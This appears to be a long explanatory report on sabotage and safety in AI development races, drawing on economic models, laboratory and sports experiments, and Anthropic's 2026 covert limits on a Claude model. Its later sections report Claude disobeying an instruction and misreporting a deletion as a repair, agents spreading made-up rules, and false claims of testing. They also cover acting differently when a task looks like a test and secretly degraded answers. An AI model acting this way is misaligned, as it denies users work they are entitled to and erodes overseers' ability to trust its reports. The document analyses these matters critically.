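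A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the basic version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all teams have chosen the same level of safety, and one of them considers cutting its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains seε/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the level of safety at which no team wants to change its choice:

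s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, all teams choose complete safety.

For example, with μ = 1, full enmity and two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and enmity of only 0.5, both choose complete safety. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because ability then matters more than the small advantage a team can gain by skimping on precautions.

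Enmity also affects whether a shared hazard deters sabotage. At e = 1, raising a rival's chance of disaster does not hurt a team, because the team would lose just as much if the rival succeeded. In the break-even condition, V corresponds to e and D to 1 − e. The first example therefore breaks even at an enmity of about 0.51, and a team with greater enmity would gain from the sabotage. This is worrying if developers see a rival's victory as a disaster in itself, for example because they expect the rival to misuse a superintelligent system.

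In this simple model, each team chooses its level of safety once, every precaution slows the team down, and no customers punish an unsafe product. The model shows how a race can lead teams that all dislike disasters to accept a high risk of one, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### More firms, more danger

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also study how the number of competitors affects safety. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

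They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Likewise, in the break-even condition, the harm from an accident doesn't affect the decision to get ahead when both developers are equally dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita adds that even firms that aren't especially public-spirited may support common rules, because the rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

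This contrasts with the tournament models, in which having more rivals reduces sabotage. A merger between leading AI developers might therefore make the race safer while giving the remaining firms more reason to sabotage each other. It is unclear which effect would be larger, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues leave sabotage out of their model and the tournament models leave out accidents.

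Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Dziuda says that in a market with few firms, extra resources can make development safer by letting firms invest in both speed and safety. Destroying a rival's computing power might therefore lead the rival to cut safety research as well as capability research. This is only an inference, because the result concerns changes to every firm's resources, not an attack on one firm.

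Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any time and would both lose all future profits in a disaster. In their model, the firms can race forever when the risk of disaster is low, but a high enough risk rules this out.

### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons for racing and calculate the size of each. Gan models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to use for capability research, while safety research receives a fixed 5 per cent. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future value of all three. Going more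 slowly can reduce this risk because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives.

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a developer will accept it. For N competing developers, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a developer prefers earlier rewards to later ones. The term κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the developers' total potential gain.

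With three developers, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points. The hazard externality adds 0.5 points, because each developer's speed endangers all three but each considers only its own loss. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5 points. If one rule set the same research share for all three, the hurdle would be only the 0.25 per cent from discounting, because no developer could get ahead and the rule would reflect all three developers' losses.

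In Gan's main scenario, racing developers put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint gains, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent. Removing only the contest lowers the chance from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between the two outcomes. But if each developer first takes full account of the hazard it adds, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores most of the danger it causes responds more strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65 per cent of the gap.

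These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of κ so that developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest's 7.5 points are therefore the amount needed to reach this assumed speed after accounting for discounting and the hazard externality, not a measurement of how developers behave. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers beyond the assumed speed. Gan also leaves out the revenue that developers earn from customers during the takeoff.

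The model still gives a rough idea of what slowing a rival might be worth. With the fitted value of κ and two otherwise level developers, delaying one by about 16 days raises the other's chance of winning by 0.01, the gain in the first break-even example. A few weeks of repairs to a rival's safety tests could therefore produce a gain of that size, if delay affects the chance of winning as Gan assumes.

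Gan's results also suggest that weaker safety research could make developers less cautious. When safety research at all three developers is a quarter less productive, they put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89 per cent. They have less reason to wait because waiting teaches them less about safety. Gan does not model an attack on one developer, but the result suggests that a victim whose safety research had become less useful might hurry.

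### Who loses when one firm has an accident

The break-even condition assumes that an accident does a developer the same amount of harm whoever causes it. This is reasonable for a catastrophe that ruins every company, but less so for smaller accidents. These can cause reputational spillover, in which one company's failure changes how people see its competitors. Customers may switch to a rival if they blame the company, but if they blame AI in general, they may use less of everyone's products, and governments may impose stricter rules on the whole industry.

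Suppose a rival's accident would cost a developer 20 through public distrust and new regulation, but would also bring it customers worth 30. The accident's net cost to the developer is negative, D = −10, so the developer gains from damaging its rival's safety work even if this does not slow the rival. In the first example, with x set to zero, the sabotage is worth 0.1 before subtracting the cost of carrying it out.

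But a saboteur can't choose how bad the accident will be. If nine in ten accidents would bring it a net gain of 10 and the tenth a net loss of 1,000, its average loss is 91. Sabotage that failed to slow the rival would then not be worthwhile, despite the likely boost to sales. A developer that dismisses the tenth case as far-fetched would reach the opposite conclusion, so the deterrent depends on how seriously it takes the possibility of a catastrophe.

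Events in 2026 suggest that some of the damage from one developer's accident spreads to its competitors. After OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic had to disclose incidents of its own. *The canary in the AI coal mine*, an opinion column in Business Standard, treated OpenAI's failure as a warning about the race between the United States and China, though it accepted that the test was unrepresentative and had done no serious harm. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin describes how a series of incidents and warnings from researchers brought the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate. Neither article measures whether OpenAI's customers moved to its competitors, so even the direction of the commercial effect remains uncertain.

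## What experiments and field studies of contests found

The models of sabotage and shared risk describe how a calculating contestant would behave. They are easiest to test in a laboratory, where the experimenter sees every act of sabotage, including those the victim never notices. Sport also offers some evidence, because referees record at least some foul play. Companies keep hardly any such records, so anyone who applies these findings to AI developers has to extrapolate from studies of students, footballers and judo fighters.

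### Larger prizes in the laboratory

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) put students into groups of four for 30 rounds. One student acted as the employer and set the pay of the other three, choosing a gap of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 points between the winner's prize and the losers'. Each worker then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which raised their own output, and a sabotage level from 0 to 50, which lowered the output of both colleagues. Both cost points, and sabotage cost more. The worker with the highest output, after a random draw for luck was included, won. In all, 336 students took part in five versions of the experiment.

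With these costs, the tournament model predicts that each extra point of prize gap will raise effort by 0.29 and sabotage by 0.08. The students' effort rose by only 0.11 and their sabotage by 0.04, about two fifths and one half of the predicted increases. Because effort fell further short, a larger prize gap benefited the employer less than the model predicts, with output rising by only 0.03 per point, about a quarter of the prediction. The 2011 journal version also reports more effort and more sabotage at larger gaps.

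One weakness is that the employers chose the gap themselves, so workers may have been reacting to that choice as well as to the money. *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview* (Amegashie, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch in which there was more sabotage when a participant set the prizes than when the experimenters fixed them. Nobody sets the prize in AI, so this part of the effect may not apply.

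The students also sabotaged each other when the prize gap was zero and sabotage could only lose them points. Workers in the basic version still chose an average level of 5.7, compared with 11.0 when there was a gap. The experiment doesn't show whether this came from spite, curiosity or confusion about the rules.

The basic version used neutral language and asked workers only to choose "numbers A and B". In another version, the instructions referred to employers and employees and called the second number sabotage. Average sabotage was a quarter lower in this version, at 7.1 compared with 9.5, although the difference is only marginally significant when the groups are compared directly.

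Letting all four participants send each other messages had a larger effect. Sabotage fell to 4.4, and effort rose from 34 to 44. Part of the improvement came from employers giving up the prize gap, which they did in 60 per cent of rounds, compared with 29 per cent in the basic version. But the effect of the messages on effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when nobody had future cooperation to protect.

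### Misreporting a rival's work

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, effort was a number that students typed into a computer. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) gave 160 students real work instead. The students, in groups of eight, spent 30 minutes printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them. Each student then counted the others' envelopes and rated their quality. A postal worker, who had no stake in the result, did the same, so the researchers could tell when students misreported.

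Some groups earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others also competed for a $25 bonus for the best worker. In both cases only the supervisor's assessment affected pay. In a third set of groups, both pay and the bonus depended on the average of the supervisor's and the other students' assessments, so students could improve their own chances of winning the bonus by marking the others down.

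The bonus alone raised average production from 13.7 envelopes to 14.8. When the students' assessments also counted, production fell to 12.3, lower than with no bonus. The students also credited each other with about two fewer quality-adjusted envelopes than the postal worker did. Fewer than half of their counts were correct, compared with almost 80 per cent when they were simply paid by the piece. They mainly undercounted people who had produced more than them, and reported a four-envelope lead as about three. The 2010 journal version also concludes that tournaments increase effort only without such office politics.

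Even so, the students were much more honest than the theory predicts. Misreporting carried no penalty, and the best strategy for winning the bonus was to report zero envelopes for everyone else. In the groups where this would have been profitable, only nine of roughly 280 counts were zero.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that students in these groups produced less because they expected unfair treatment. Only 60 per cent expected the others to count their work correctly, and the drop disappears once the analysis takes this expectation into account. But the researchers asked about it at the end of the session, so some students may have worked little for other reasons and then said that they had expected to be cheated.

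Undercounting did not damage the envelopes, so it is more like unfairly reviewing a competitor's product than damaging its research. The parallel would be closer if AI developers graded each other's safety tests and a poor grade could delay a release.

These laboratory studies do not settle whether Konrad is right that sabotage declines as the number of rivals grows. The prediction concerns attacks on a single rival, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that in nearly all such experiments, one act of sabotage reduced the output of every other contestant. So although Harbring and Irlenbusch report that the number of contestants had almost no effect in their earlier experiments, that result doesn't test the prediction.

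### Sport and the workplace

When the Spanish football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three and kept a draw at one, the gap between winning and drawing doubled. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta compared league matches before and after the change with matches that the same teams played in another competition, where the rewards had stayed the same. Harbring and Irlenbusch report that Garicano and Palacios-Huerta used forwards and shots on goal as measures of effort, and defenders and yellow cards as measures of sabotage. Both effort and sabotage tended to increase, and Carpenter and colleagues add that there was no net change in scoring.

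This supports the prediction about the prize gap among professionals, who had much more at stake than the students. But the measures are rough, because fielding an extra defender is ordinary competition and a yellow card depends on the referee as well as the player.

A 2009 rule change in judo weakened the deterrent against sabotage, in this case breaking up an opponent's attack in an unsporting way. Amegashie reports that Balafoutas and colleagues studied 1,422 world championship fights and found that such behaviour increased considerably after the change. Less able fighters were more likely to use it, and abler fighters were more likely to be the victims. If fighting styles were already changing for other reasons, comparing earlier and later championships would overstate the rule's effect.

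German football shows a similar difference between strong and weak teams. In *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues analysed 765 top-division matches from 2005 to 2008, using betting odds to identify the favourites. Underdogs committed a larger share of the fouls, while favourites relied more on successful tackles. This fits the model in which the stronger contestant concentrates on effort, but weaker teams may also foul more because they spend more of the match defending.

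Matches between unequal teams were also less intense. Horse racing offers further evidence that close contests encourage foul play. In a handicap race, the better horses carry extra weight to even out the field. Amegashie reports that Brown and Chowdhury examined 9,646 British races from 2010 and found that interference, such as forcing another horse off its line, was substantially more likely in handicap races. A third of that year's 2,564 allegations of interference (847) ended in a guilty verdict, so accusations are an unreliable count of sabotage even in a sport where officials watch for it.

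There is less evidence from ordinary workplaces. In a survey, Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey asked workers in Australian manufacturing how willing the others in their group were to help. Workers reported less help where promotion offered larger rewards. Harbring and Irlenbusch caution that the questions were sensitive, that workers had no incentive to answer honestly, and that company culture could affect the results. The survey also asked about helping rather than causing damage, so it is more relevant to whether competing developers share safety techniques than to whether they attack each other's research.

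### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had pairs of people recruited online choose between speed and safety, which none of the contests above did. Each person played a company racing the other's for technological supremacy. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 0.2 chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

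Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a player who chose Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. But at the end of the race, the winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

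The experiment measures how readily people cut corners on their own safety. Players could not undermine a rival's safety or slow the rival down. The game also had no shared hazard, because one player's setback did not harm the other.

The choice was difficult because a player could expect to gain from a small cut in safety that the rival didn't match, but both could expect to do very badly if they both kept cutting. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe tie with 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one Unsafe round out of nine brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

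Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. They chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group only after the first results came in.

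The finding about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis and is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis includes the player's first-round choice. When players had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, and those ahead took slightly more risk.

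The rival's last move predicted behaviour more reliably. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This is still an association, because each choice also depends on what both players did earlier in the race. If players were in fact reacting to the rival's move, seeing a competitor cut corners may put more pressure on a developer than its position in the race does.

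### Language models playing the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the two-player race under the same rules, with each model playing against itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4 nano 54 per cent.

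The next table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round. The first row gives the prediction of an evolutionary model in which players tend to copy whichever of four simple strategies earns the most.

| Unsafe choices (per cent, rounded) | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
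| Evolutionary model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

The evolutionary model's predictions differ most from people's choices at the highest risk, where the model predicts almost no Unsafe choices and people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Carelessness may not be the reason, because the model includes only four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and copying the rival after starting with one or the other. Under these strategies, a player who starts with Safe never chooses Unsafe unless the rival does so first, even though the rules reward a single Unsafe choice against a rival who stays Safe. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, reacted more sharply to risk than people did, choosing Unsafe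 almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

Players who choose Unsafe at similar rates can also behave differently. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's choices, but it helped little in predicting those of GPT-5.4 nano, which chose Unsafe about as often as people did. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, which chose Unsafe much less often. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's races all fell into two.

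The results from language models add little support for the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking. In races with three to five players, GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. But the order reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as more willing to take risks. In the two-player race, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

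The models also may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The seven larger models may well understand the game better, but we can't tell from their choices alone. The results therefore describe how certain models respond to certain instructions, and are poor evidence of how an AI company would behave.

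### From contests to AI firms

The best-supported prediction is that a larger prize gap leads to more sabotage. Studies found this among students and, with rougher measures, among professional footballers, and there is no obvious reason why companies would be different. But the largest prize gap in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment was worth 96 cents a round, and none of the data show whether sabotage would keep rising in proportion if the prize were a dominant position in AI.

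Higher stakes also make the consequences of being caught more serious. The students did not risk lawsuits, lost customers or criminal charges. Footballers and judo fighters face penalties, but they commit most of their fouls in front of a referee and know roughly what the penalty for each will be. A developer that tampered with a competitor's research would try to avoid detection altogether. Amegashie describes an experiment in which contestants sabotaged each other less when the victim could learn who had done it. Laboratory experiments with anonymous players may therefore be a reasonable guide to acts that a company believes nobody can trace, but a poor guide to acts that it expects to have to defend.

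A company also needs several people to carry out sabotage, whereas a student decides alone. Engineers can refuse, tell a journalist or take what they know to a competitor. The word "sabotage" seems to have put off some students who risked nothing by choosing it, so it might have a stronger effect on employees, who could lose their careers. But managers could avoid the word by describing the same act as protecting the company's technology, or by dividing it into tasks that each look harmless. Employees' situation would then be closer to that of the students who picked a number B.

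The experiment with messages suggests that communication between competitors can reduce sabotage, but only while they expect to compete again. The benefit disappeared in the last round, and a developer convinced that the next generation of models will decide the race is in the same position as the students in that round. The employer also received the messages and could respond by removing the gap between the prizes, a power that no one in AI has.

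The AI race experiments concern a different danger, that competition makes developers neglect their own safety work. Participants risked only their own earnings, so the results can't show how people behave when an accident would hurt everyone. None of these experiments has tested whether fear of a shared accident deters sabotage. The race game could test this if players could pay to raise a rival's chance of a setback, and if a setback could cost both players their earnings.

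## Degrading the AI tools that rivals use

In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, a student could damage a colleague's output by typing a number. An AI developer has a similar opportunity when a rival's engineers use the developer's models to write code, run experiments and check results, because it controls how well the models work and can treat some requests differently from others. It can refuse a request openly, or it can give a worse answer than the model is capable of without telling the customer. In June 2026 Anthropic chose the second option for its new model, Claude Fable 5, then reversed the decision within about two days.

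### How a seller can weaken its own model

Anthropic listed its methods in the model's system card, the developer's description of a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage the day after launch. With prompt modification, the seller's software rewrites or adds to a request before the model receives it. Steering vectors push the model's answers in a chosen direction by changing its internal calculations as it runs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small number of the model's parameters, for example to make it worse at one kind of task. With all three, the user still gets an answer but cannot directly tell that it is weaker than usual.

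A seller can also limit one of a model's skills during training. Every customer then gets the weaker version, whereas the other methods can target certain requests.

A weakened answer can harm a researcher's work more than a refusal. Suppose a researcher uses a competitor's model to write code for testing a new safety method. If the code is poor but runs without errors, the method may appear to fail, and the researcher may abandon an idea that works.

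A drop in quality is weak evidence of intent, however, because sellers often adjust their products and some adjustments turn out badly. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls that developers had complained earlier in the year that changes Anthropic quietly made to Claude Code, its programming tool, had made the tool perform worse.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

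Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Fable had extra safeguards for general use. When a request touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, for example, the system notified the user and passed the request to an older model.

Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models, the most capable of their kind, differently. Fable would still answer them, but less effectively, and the user would not see that anything had changed. Anthropic said it added this limit because recent models can speed up their own development. The first version of the *System Card* gave three examples of such work: building the software for a model's first long stage of training, building systems that spread training across many chips, and designing the chips.

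Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Those organisations could have had a much larger share of their own requests affected. If they made up 0.1 per cent of customers and each used Claude as much as the average customer, about 30 per cent of their requests would have received weakened answers. If they used it ten times as much, the share would have been about 3 per cent.

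Anthropic gave further reasons in its *System Card* (2026), which it revised on 11 June. It worried about the overall pace of AI development, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. In particular, it did not want to help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a filter would also stop customers who were willing to break the terms.

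Critics objected to both the restriction and its secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety was a pretext for monopoly. Goldman quotes both men, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert, who called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned".

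Anthropic dropped the secrecy late on 10 June. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reproduces its statement to WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff", along with the company's apology. From then on, when a request in Anthropic's own apps triggered the filter, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user received a notice. When the request came from a developer's software connected directly to Claude, the system blocked it and returned a reason, unless the developer had chosen to switch automatically to another model.

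The restriction itself remained, as The Next Web (2026) stressed. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this whole category of refusals.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Several news reports described the June safeguard inaccurately. The original safeguard weakened Fable's own answers without switching models, and Anthropic described it on page 13 of the system card. Switching to a lesser model was the remedy. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reports that researchers discovered Fable was quietly passing requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation did not mention the restriction. Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power* makes the same mistake about switching.

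The word "undisclosed" was still in use in the autumn, for example in *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026). The word is accurate only in that users received no notice when the safeguard affected their own requests. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* had correctly reported in June that Anthropic itself said it was degrading these answers.

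Still, the disclosure was easy to miss. The system card ran to 319 pages, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's launch announcement left out this category. A customer who read only the announcement would have learned about the visible safeguards but not the hidden one.

### Distillation and the defences against it

Fable 5 also had a separate safeguard against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Those answers may concern any subject, including ordinary programming or mathematics. The safeguard against frontier development covered requests for help with building a model, even if the customer never trained anything on the answers. The original system card listed the distillation safeguard among the visible ones.

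In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy Claude's coding and reasoning through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the accounts had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Next Web reports that in April the White House called such campaigns industrial-scale theft. The figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't measure how much the other companies' models improved.

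Claude was never officially on sale in China, but developers there had long found ways to use it. The safeguards on Fable 5 seem to have made that harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Next Web, thought Chinese developers might now find it nearly impossible to speed up their own work with Anthropic's latest model. Fable 5.2 followed in November with stronger defences against distillation, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

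Blocking distillation is not sabotage, because it protects the seller's technology without damaging the rival's own work. Deliberately giving suspected copiers wrong answers would come much closer to sabotage, since the errors would end up in the rival's model. It could also harm innocent customers whose heavy use looked like copying.

### Skills that Anthropic held back in Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, as the June pair were. This time the company imposed its limits on language-model design and chip code during training. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, a Romanian account of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the changes do not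 affect ordinary programming.

A limit of this kind makes the model worse at certain work than it might have been. Unlike the June safeguard, it involves no filter that recognises a forbidden request and weakens the reply. Customers know about the limit in general from the documentation, but they cannot tell whether it caused a particular poor answer.

The same release loosened other restrictions. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocked requests in early testing than with Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. These figures don't show how often the model did poor work on AI research, because a model that lacks a skill can fail at a request that no filter blocks.

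*Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that Mythos 5.2 gave up without running an experiment in 63 per cent of research tests. Leaving such an obvious gap seems an unlikely form of sabotage, since a saboteur would want the work to look complete, but a user whose project stopped for this reason might well suspect it.

It is also unclear from the figure why the model stopped. It may have lacked the skill, misread the instructions or been too cautious. It may also have behaved differently because the task looked like a test. Help Net Security reports that both versions' outputs mentioned this possibility more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The 63 per cent may therefore not apply to customers' projects.

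### The accusations of November

After several days of developers accusing Claude of spoiling their machine-learning work, the complaints spread widely on the night of 26 November. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes the two best-known cases. The entrepreneur Pietro Schirano went further than either accuser. Playtech reports that he accused Claude of sabotaging AI research at every stage and built a tool called DoNotSabotage, which stops software from sending tasks to Claude.

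The first case came from Astropulse, an artist who trains models to draw pixel art. A model that Claude had helped build still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon drew clean ones after 4,000. Astropulse complained that Claude had ignored explicit instructions, slowed the training and built something other than what it had described, although the tests had passed.

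One project went much better than the other, but the comparison does not show why. The two models may have differed in design, in which case 4,000 steps of each would not be equivalent. The artist may also have learned from the first attempt before starting the second. One run with each assistant is not enough to distinguish these explanations from sabotage or luck.

The second case is much better documented. Jake Kozloski runs Keeper, a matchmaking company that uses AI to predict whom its members will find attractive. He published a timeline based on the company's work logs, internal messages and code history, along with four partly redacted documents. According to the timeline, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference about looks unless it made the predictions less accurate. Claude agreed. Within an hour, one of its helper agents, a copy of the model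 working on part of the task, had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside. Half an hour later, another added skin tone.

On 22 October Claude assured an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. A few hours later, a review agent recommended leaving the decision to a human, but the agent repairing the code deleted the preferences anyway. Claude then reported the change as a repair. Keeper says about 6.5 per cent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all those preferences. In nearly a quarter of these cases, other traits disappeared too, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost both.

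If the timeline is accurate, Claude disobeyed a clear instruction and gave a false account of its work. This is a serious fault in a commercial product, but it doesn't look like an attack on a competitor. Keeper runs a dating service, and preferences about skin tone have nothing to do with frontier AI. The same rule also discarded preferences for other features that Keeper's system didn't track, such as freckles, which suggests the code was crude. The limits in Fable 5.2 can't explain the deletion, because it happened more than two weeks before that model's release and Claude Opus 5.5 is credited in the code history.

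The timeline fits Anthropic's explanation that Claude can keep following rules it made up during long tasks. One agent invented a rule, others adopted it, and in November a different agent was still applying it on a new task. Playtech reports that Anthropic says the same kind of problem occurs in its own projects. Excessive caution does not explain the false reports, but Claude also makes false reports when no rival is involved. In its June system card, Anthropic described cases from its own work in which Claude claimed to have tested something end to end when it had not, and tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

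Anthropic denies having trained Claude to sabotage work. This does not rule out a model doing so without anyone having intended it. The system card lists undermining research at other large AI developers among the ways a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could cause harm. Anthropic judged the overall risk from such behaviour to be very low.

### What a model's confession can prove

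Some of the accusers asked an AI model whether sabotage had taken place. Kozloski told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code, a request that suggested its own answer, and Neon reported that Claude had done so deliberately in two places. Neon could find a harmful line of code and describe what it did, but it had no access to the training or internal calculations that produced the line, so its claim about intention was a guess.

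Such audits can mislead even if the auditor is fairly good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 software projects contain sabotage. The auditor correctly flags 9 of them, but because it is looking for sabotage, it also flags 297 of the 990 clean projects (30 per cent). Only 9 of its 306 accusations, about 3 per cent, are correct.

Asking Claude is no better. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, warned that a chatbot may accept blame and apologise even when its original decision was justified, Playtech reports. A denial would prove just as little, because Claude's reports of its own work are sometimes false. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic's researchers to check its statements about itself against evidence of its internal states.

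Logs are more useful than confessions because they record what a model did and when. Keeper's logs can show that an agent deleted the preferences after being told to keep them. To learn more about why it did so, researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for Mythos 5 and studied, among other things, why the model stopped tasks early. Outsiders would need access to the model's weights to repeat the analysis.

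### A test that could settle the question

A convincing test would compare research that might help Anthropic's rivals with equally difficult work that would not. For example, testers could ask Claude to build a training program for a language model and a very similar one for a weather model. They would repeat each task many times, plan the analysis in advance and have experts grade the code without knowing who or what had written it. Other companies' models, and older versions of Claude, would do the same tasks. This would show whether the language-model tasks were simply harder. The main explanations predict different results:

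| Explanation | Language-model work | Similar work on other subjects | Claude's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
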